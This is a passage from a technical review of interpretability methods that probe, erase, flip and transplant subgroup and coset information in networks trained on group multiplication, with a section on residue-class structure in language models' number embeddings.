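Step 6 matters because removing many directions can damage a network regardless of what information they carry. The table gives Jiang's averages for S3, with up to 100 directions removed from layers of 128 dimensions. The loss is a share of the network's accuracy above chance. Chance accuracy for the probe is about 17%.

| Network | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe | Loss | Loss with random directions |
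|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Mamba | 97 | 22.2% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| LSTM | 100 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| GRU | 100 | 34.9% | 85.3% | 2.8% |

Only Mamba-2 reached chance within the limit in every run. The LSTM lost nearly all of its accuracy while a new probe could still identify the product 56% of the time. By the refit check, much of what the original probe could read was still there, so the loss doesn't show that the LSTM needed all of it.

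Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models on parity and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. Pythia-160M, a transformer, lost 0.71 of its accuracy above chance and Mamba-130M lost 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random directions were removed instead. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The removal was again incomplete, since new probes still averaged 54% and 64% accuracy, above the 50% expected by chance.

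Removing all the information that linear probes can detect can still leave information that the network uses. In one four-layer Mamba network trained on parity, removing 23 directions reduced the accuracy of new probes to 51%, but the network's own accuracy didn't fall. The answer must have survived in a form that the linear probes missed, perhaps in the length of the activation vector (own deduction).

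Removing a single yes-or-no label took surprisingly many directions in the four-layer networks, between 66 and 100 on average. Part of the reason may be that each probe picks a poor direction, as in the rescaling example. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares iterative nullspace projection with two alternatives. For a yes-or-no label, mean projection removes one direction, the line between the average activation for label 1 and the average for label 0. LEACE also makes the two averages equal, while changing the activations as little as possible. Both alternatives explained a model's behaviour better than iterative nullspace projection, and both passed control tests in two settings.

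In the rescaling example, the line between the averages has direction (1, 1/2), and removing it deletes both copies of y. Whenever the averages are equal, every linear score has the same average on both labels, so no linear probe can separate the labels perfectly (own working). A probe may still do somewhat better than chance, so mean projection needs a refit check too.

### Changing the same activations that the probe reads

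A probe and an intervention have to use the same array of activations from the same point in the network. This is easy to get wrong. A Mamba block returns its own output and the running total from earlier blocks as two separate arrays, and the activation after the block is their sum. Jiang found that saving only the running total gives activations from one block too early, which differ from the correct ones by 31% in the middle of the pretrained network and by over 90% at either end. Standard software for Pythia can cause a similar mismatch, because the last activation it returns has already gone through a final normalization step, while an ablation changes the activation before that step.

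For a subgroup probe on a transformer, "after the attention layer" could mean the layer's output alone or the running total to which the network adds that output. A probe might detect A5 membership in the output when the running total already contains the same information from earlier layers. If we then removed A5 membership from the output alone, the network could still get that information from the running total (own example).

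A researcher who rescales the activations must also convert the probe's direction back to the original coordinates before removing it. This conversion divides each weight by that coordinate's spread, which gives more weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In pretrained Mamba on the parity task, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it reduced accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang therefore disregards the result of removing a single direction unless that direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

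The layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where the network is most sensitive. On brackets, the probe for pretrained Mamba was most accurate at the last layer, where removing its direction lowered accuracy by 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the same kind of removal lowered accuracy by 46%. These results measure only how much the network depends on a single direction, but they are a good reason to test several layers.

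### Erasing a subgroup

The choice of label matters as much for an intervention as for a probe. Suppose the answer depends on a layer, and a researcher erases from it all information about which coset of H contains ab. If H has index k, the network can then pick the right coset, and so the right product, at most 1/k of the time, or 50% for A5 (own working). This holds whatever algorithm the network uses, because the product determines its own coset. Erasing the product's coset label is therefore a poor test of whether the network uses the subgroup to multiply.

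Jiang's results on parity and S3 have the same limitation. The probes, mostly at the last layer, predicted the answers the networks were trained to give. Deleting the answer just before the output should make accuracy collapse. The drops in accuracy show that the removal affected directions the output depends on, but they are little evidence of how the network computed the answer.

A small loss after erasing the product label would be more surprising. It would suggest that the network can recover the coset from other information, as in the S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, where the standard irrep already distinguishes all 120 permutations.

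Erasing the factors' membership in an earlier layer is more informative. For A5, the researcher could use mean projection at the equals sign, after the first attention layer, to remove whether a is even. If the network works out the parity of ab from the parity of a, its answers should often fall in the wrong coset. The researcher should report how often the answer is in the right coset, and how often it is the right element when the coset is right. A fall in only the first number would suggest that the network uses subgroup membership, while a general fall in accuracy could come from any kind of damage.

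The random-set control also applies here: the researcher erases membership in many random sets R of 60 permutations in the same way and compares the damage with that from erasing subgroup membership. The refit check should use held-out elements. Otherwise, in a wide layer, iterative nullspace projection would keep removing directions that merely identify individual elements (own deduction).

### Flipping a subgroup

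Instead of removing the parity of a, a researcher can reverse it and check whether the answer moves to the other coset. This is a steering test, because it predicts where the answer should go. Let u be the direction, of length 1, from the average activation for odd a to the average for even a, and let m be the midpoint between the two averages. Replacing h with

h′ = h − 2((h − m)·u)u

swaps the averages. An even a should then look odd to the rest of the network, at least along this direction.

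The flip may not change the network's top answer even if the network uses the sign. Suppose the score for a possible answer c is A times the character of the standard irrep at abc⁻¹, plus B times sign(abc⁻¹), with A and B positive. The flip lowers the right answer's score from 4A + B to 4A − B, and the best answers in the other coset then score 2A + B, so the network changes its answer only if B > A. The average score of the 60 even permutations minus that of the 60 odd ones is a more sensitive measure. The standard irrep contributes nothing to this difference, so the flip should reverse its sign whatever the sizes of A and B (own working).

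Flipping both factors gives a further check. Since sign(a) × sign(b) doesn't change when both signs reverse, the second flip should undo the effect of the first. If the first flip had its effect only by damaging the network in general, a second would probably make the damage worse.

For a subgroup with more than two cosets, the researcher can transplant the coset information from one input into another, since there is no single opposite coset to move to. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* did this in six recurrent networks trained on running products in A5. At the stage of training it tested, the networks could identify which of the 20 cosets of a three-element subgroup contained the product, but not yet the product itself.

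The experiment used pairs of sequences whose products after 50 elements lay in different cosets. It replaced the values along a few directions of one sequence's network state with those from the other sequence, the donor. The network then read the remaining 50 elements of the original sequence. If the network uses the coset, its later answers should lie in the coset obtained by multiplying the donor's coset by those elements.

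When the experiment transplanted a few directions from a donor, the answers followed the donor's coset 90.0–99.9% of the time. Three directions were enough in four of the networks, and seven in the other two. When the experiment replaced all the other directions instead, 89.1–99.9% of the answers stayed with the original coset. In the two networks with seven directions, the experiment also transplanted a group of three and a group of four separately. At most 21% of answers followed the donor when either group was transplanted alone, but over 99% did when both were transplanted together.

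This is the best causal evidence here that a network can use cosets of a subgroup that isn't normal. The network has to multiply the transplanted coset by new elements, so the test does more than overwrite a finished answer. But these networks read long sequences and hadn't yet learned the full product, so the result may not hold for a network that has fully learned a fixed multiplication table.

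The same experiments show another risk of rescaling activations. Linear classifiers identified the coset accurately whether they were fitted to the original activations or to rescaled ones. Transplanting the directions found in the original activations changed the network's answers, but transplanting those found in the rescaled activations could have little effect.

### Removing whole irreps

A researcher can also remove an irrep from the embeddings before the network does any multiplication. Stefanou did this in *Irreducible representations versus cosets* for a one-layer transformer trained on C113. The embedding table has one row per group element, so each column is a function on the group. Stefanou subtracted one irrep block from every column and measured how much the test loss rose.

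Three blocks, each corresponding to one frequency, held 94.0% of the squared weight in the embeddings. Removing any one of them raised the loss by between 9.0 and 17.4 nats, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. Random guessing among 113 answers has a loss of 4.7 nats (own arithmetic), so the damaged network was giving wrong answers with high confidence. Removing any of the other 53 blocks raised the loss by at most 0.047 nats. With only the three large blocks left, the network still got 97.4% of test pairs right. C113 has no subgroups to test, but the experiment is an example of a clear result.

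These losses show what a finished network relies on, but not what the task requires, because a network trained without one of the three frequencies might use another instead. Jeong and colleagues tested what the S5 task requires by restricting the embeddings throughout training. When they allowed only a single 16-dimensional block, which excludes the sign, the median network reached 95% test accuracy at step 150, compared with step 64,050 without the restriction. A network can therefore learn S5 without the sign in its embeddings, although unrestricted networks usually learn the sign.

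They also tried the reverse, keeping only the constant and sign blocks under the same restriction on the output weights. Every network got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right. With the constant block alone, every network got 75. By my arithmetic, these numbers are close to 1/60 and 1/120 of the test pairs, as we'd expect if the sign only narrows the answer to one coset of A5.

Stefanou had more trouble removing coset information. For the dihedral and dicyclic groups of order 104, Stefanou first deleted the directions that separated the coset averages. The damage was large and variable, but Stefanou didn't rely on this result because those directions overlap with irreps the network needs.

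Stefanou then considered the opposite test, which would keep the coset directions and delete everything else. If the network used cosets to compute its answers, it should still work after the deletion. But in every 64-dimensional network that Stefanou checked, the coset directions filled all 64 dimensions, so there was nothing left to delete. Separating k cosets can take k − 1 directions, which adds up to 89 for the seven normal subgroups that Stefanou probed (indices 2, 2, 2, 4, 8, 26 and 52; own arithmetic). In a network four times as wide, the coset directions took up 96 of 256 dimensions, which leaves room for the test.

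A similar test may be possible without a wider network (own deduction). The C113 method removes functions on the group from the embedding table, so it works at any width. In the dicyclic group, the 12 two-dimensional irreps that coset units can't use account for 48 of the 104 dimensions in the space of functions. If a network multiplied entirely by cosets, removing these irreps from its embeddings should not lower its accuracy. If it instead relied on them to tell each element g from zg, where z is the half-turn, removing them would make the embeddings of g and zg identical. Its accuracy over the whole multiplication table could then be no higher than 50%, by a theorem that Jeong and colleagues prove.

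## Residue classes in the number embeddings of language models

Many language models have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. Under addition modulo 1,000, these numbers form the cyclic group C1000. The multiples of 10 are a subgroup, and its ten cosets are the residue classes modulo 10, each containing the numbers with the same last digit. The multiples of 2 and of 5 are also subgroups. A probe that predicts n mod T (the remainder when n is divided by T) from the embedding of n is therefore a subgroup probe. Web text doesn't come with labels for these classes, although, unlike a multiplication table, it may include the statement that 48 is even (own example).

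Fu and colleagues trained language models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text and probed their embeddings in this way. They used a ten-fold split with three seeds and tested each probe on numbers held out of its training. Holding numbers out matters because a probe on 1,024-dimensional embeddings can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 numbers (own deduction).

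The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent, where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect probe. Gated DeltaNet is a recent architecture that updates a running state as it processes text.

| Model | Even or odd (T = 2) | Last digit (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | near 0 | near 0 |

For the transformer, a kappa of 85 means that the probe got the last digit right for 87% of held-out numbers (own calculation). Remainders modulo 5 were harder, with a kappa of 64 (71% accuracy), even though the last digit determines them. This can happen if the embeddings place the ten digits around a circle, with 0 opposite 5. A probe with ten classes could then score 100%, but one with five classes could score at most 60% (own calculation). A researcher who probed only for the larger subgroup, the multiples of 5, would underestimate how much information the embeddings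 contain.

### Why Fourier power is not enough

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that language models represent numbers with periodic features. These features appear as peaks, typically at periods 2, 5 and 10, in the Fourier transform of each embedding coordinate as a function of the number n. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like representations in six models from three families.

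Fu and colleagues found the peaks in every model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. Round numbers such as 50 and 100 are probably common enough to produce the peaks. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, yet a probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings.

Their theorem separates the two properties. Let Φ be the total Fourier power at the harmonics of period T, which are the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. The between-class scatter measures how far the average embeddings of the T classes lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter measures how far individual embeddings lie from their own class average. For N numbers, with N a multiple of T, the total between-class scatter equals Φ/N.

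If Φ is zero, all the class averages coincide, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. This is the cyclic case of the earlier orthogonality proof, but the conclusion is slightly too strong, because a linear probe reaches 51% accuracy on even numbers at frequency 1 in C100. The conclusion does hold for logistic regression fitted to all N numbers, because the best fit then has zero weights (own derivation).

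The other half of the theorem says that a large Φ doesn't guarantee a successful probe. Fu and colleagues prove it with an embedding that has only one coordinate:

e(n) = A(n mod T) + B⌊n/T⌋

Here ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down, so for T = 10 the number 137 gets the value 7A + 13B. The first term separates the classes, and the second spreads out the numbers within each class. The table uses A = 5 and the numbers 0 to 999. I calculated its values myself, except for the accuracy bound.

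| | B = 0.03 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class scatter | 206 | 206 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.75 | about 2.1 million |
| Best accuracy on the last digit | 100% | at most 10.9% |

With B = 0.03, every number ending in 7 has a value between 35 and 38, and the next class starts at 40. With B = 50, the embedding is 5n, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten intervals, and within a long interval only about one number in ten has the predicted digit.

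*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered the values of numbers that its probes had not been fitted on. This alone doesn't establish whether a linear probe could sort those numbers by residue class, because an embedding can encode a number's size without encoding its last digit in a linearly readable form.

The construction has one weakness as an explanation of the LSTM. When the classes interleave completely, the power at period 10 is at most 23% higher than at neighbouring frequencies, which would hardly look like a peak (own working). A noisy embedding is a better example. Suppose even numbers have the value 0.2 and odd numbers −0.2, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 2 is about 40 times the noise level, but the best threshold classifies only about 58% of numbers correctly (own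 arithmetic). This is because the Fourier transform adds a weak pattern over all the numbers, while the probe must classify each number separately.

The direction of the scatter also matters. If the two terms of e(n) pointed in different directions, a probe could ignore the second and read the last digit perfectly (own deduction). Fu and colleagues found that the variance of the LSTM's within-class scatter was 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cut this ratio to 1,048. Kappa then rose from chance to 85 for even and odd numbers and to 39 for the last digit.

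### What in the text makes the classes separable

Fu and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the transformer's training to find out where the separable classes come from. The table gives kappa for the last digit.

| Change to training | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
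| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by an independent random draw | near 0 |

The random draws in the last row keep the overall frequency of each number but destroy its connection with the surrounding words and numbers. The Fourier peaks remained under all of these changes, so token frequencies alone can produce them. Separable classes, however, require information about each number's context, and both the surrounding words and the other numbers contribute some of that information.

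The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also affected the result. Kappa for the last digit was 85.4 in the transformer and 77.8 in Gated DeltaNet with the newer optimiser Muon, compared with 72.1 and 69.7 with the widely used AdamW. In Mamba-2, kappa was higher with AdamW (80.1) than with Muon (76.7). Probe scores can vary between training settings even when the data and architecture are the same, which is another reason to be cautious about a single negative result in a group network.

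In the transformer, both the peaks and the probe scores rose smoothly throughout training. Separable classes can therefore develop without grokking, at least on text. Kvinge and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions found through grokking contain more algebraic structure. This may still hold for multiplication tables, where the training set is small enough to memorise.

### Addition with and without wrap-around

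Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights on nothing but addition. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the model read them in tokens of three digits. Each token of the answer then satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the matching tokens of the two numbers and the carry is 0 or 1. The last token has no carry, so producing it is exactly multiplication in C1000 (own observation). Probes on the embeddings were almost perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers.

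In the other version, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token. Because these sums never wrap round, the roughly 500,000 training examples would be the same for addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. Kappa stayed near chance for every T. With AdamW, one run generalised after a delay and the other never did. In a further experiment on six-digit addition, the classes were separable with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit tokens, so the size of the numbers can't explain the difference.

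This is the closest the work on language models comes to the group experiments. The embeddings separated the subgroups of C1000 when the task included the group's operation, but not when it included only sums that never wrap. Fu and colleagues used only two seeds per condition in the main comparison, but the difference was large. They also used the same table for input embeddings and output scores, so training the model to predict the right residue directly changed the embeddings they probed. A group network with separate tables might show a weaker effect.

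A subgroup alone does not guarantee separable classes. When Fu and colleagues changed the notation, base 15 gave separable classes modulo 3, 5 and 15, but base 16 gave none, although C16 has a subgroup of even numbers. Like Kvinge and colleagues, they appeal to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which addition modulo 10 or 15 splits into two smaller additions but addition modulo 16 does not. Only an odd frequency distinguishes g from g + 8 in C16, and any odd frequency already distinguishes all 16 elements, so the network does not need the frequency that separates even from odd numbers (own deduction). The explanation is plausible, but it has been tested on only three bases. Bases 9 and 14 would be useful further tests, since addition splits modulo 14 but not modulo 9.

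### Larger models and longer numbers

The same probes work well on the embeddings of released models. The table gives kappa in percent for four of the eight models that Fu and colleagues tested.

| Model | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 7 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

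The multiples of 3 are a subgroup of the integers but not of C1000, where 999 + 3 wraps round to 2. The success for T = 3 and T = 7 in the larger models therefore suggests that C1000 is the wrong group for describing what these models learned from text (own deduction).

Some scores are negative, and the kappa of −10.2 for T = 7 means about 6% accuracy, when guessing would give 14% (own arithmetic). One possible reason is that numbers of similar size have similar embeddings. A probe may then give a held-out number the remainder of a close neighbour, which would be wrong because the nearest numbers with the same remainder are seven away. Holding out elements therefore doesn't guarantee that a useless probe will score exactly at chance.

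Longer numbers are a less clean test. Fu and colleagues probed numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, using the activation at the last token in a middle layer. Kappa for the last digit was at least 98, but the last token already contains that digit, so the model didn't need to combine tokens to represent it (own deduction). Kappa was close to zero for the residue mod 7 (T = 7), which depends on all the digits.

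*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) shows that this can mislead. She trained transformers to read a number digit by digit and apply one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number n and turns an odd one into 3n + 1. In base 8, a linear probe could read n mod 8 as accurately from an untrained encoder, or from the raw digits, as from a trained encoder. Training improved the probe's accuracy only on features that combine several digits, such as the first digit of the answer. Single-token numbers don't expose their residues in this way, because the model receives "137" as an arbitrary symbol, much as a group network receives an element.

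In language models, probe accuracy can also differ greatly between labels for the inputs and labels for the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) probed Llama-3.2-1B at the position where it answers an addition problem. Without the paper's extra numerical training, the probes predicted the last digits of the two inputs with 87.0% and 98.1% accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with only 12.7%, compared with about 10% for guessing. With the extra training, accuracy on the sum's last digit rose to 84.8%.

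### Symmetry in months and chords

Word embeddings can acquire group structure from text without any arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied words such as the names of the months. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on the number of months between them. They prove that if it depends only on that number, simple word embeddings consist of the Fourier modes of a cyclic group, which puts the months on a circle. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

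Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result to any finite group. If the group can permute the words without changing how often pairs occur together, the embeddings consist of matrix entries of the group's irreducible representations. They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, where the group is D12. Predicted and actual positions in the leading plane had a mean cosine similarity of 0.98.

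In this example, the major and minor chords correspond to the two cosets of the rotation subgroup (own deduction). Storan and colleagues found that none of the one-dimensional irreps was strongly present in the embeddings. The earlier proof about missing irreps implies that a linear probe on the leading plane could not separate major from minor chords perfectly, even though the whole embedding reflects the group.

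A language model doesn't necessarily use a circle in its embeddings to compute. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so finding the months arranged in a circle doesn't show that the model adds them modulo 12.

### What carries over to group networks

The distinction between power and separability applies to group networks. Even when an irrep block has a large share of the weight, a probe may not be able to read the corresponding subgroup, because several irreps may share the same few directions, as all the frequencies do in the embedding 5n. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed, the sign and standard irreps had 17 directions for their 17 functions, so a probe could read both. A study that measures irreps should therefore report the rank of the embeddings as well as the weight in each block.

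The warning about peaks matters less for group networks. A full multiplication table contains every element equally often, and a random sample of it has no periodic pattern in its frequencies. Token frequencies are therefore unlikely to be the cause if an irrep stands out clearly from the level expected of random weights. A group network also has no equivalent of decimal notation to favour the multiples of 2, 5 and 10 over other subgroups.

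Removing one kind of information from the training data would also work well for networks trained on group multiplication. For S5, a researcher could replace the answer ab with abt half the time, where t is a fixed swap, choosing at random each time the pair (a, b) appears. The answers would then contain no information about the parity of ab, so the sign irrep could not help predict them (own derivation). If a probe could separate A5 from the rest of S5 in networks trained on the ordinary table but not in these, the parity of the answers would be the likely cause.
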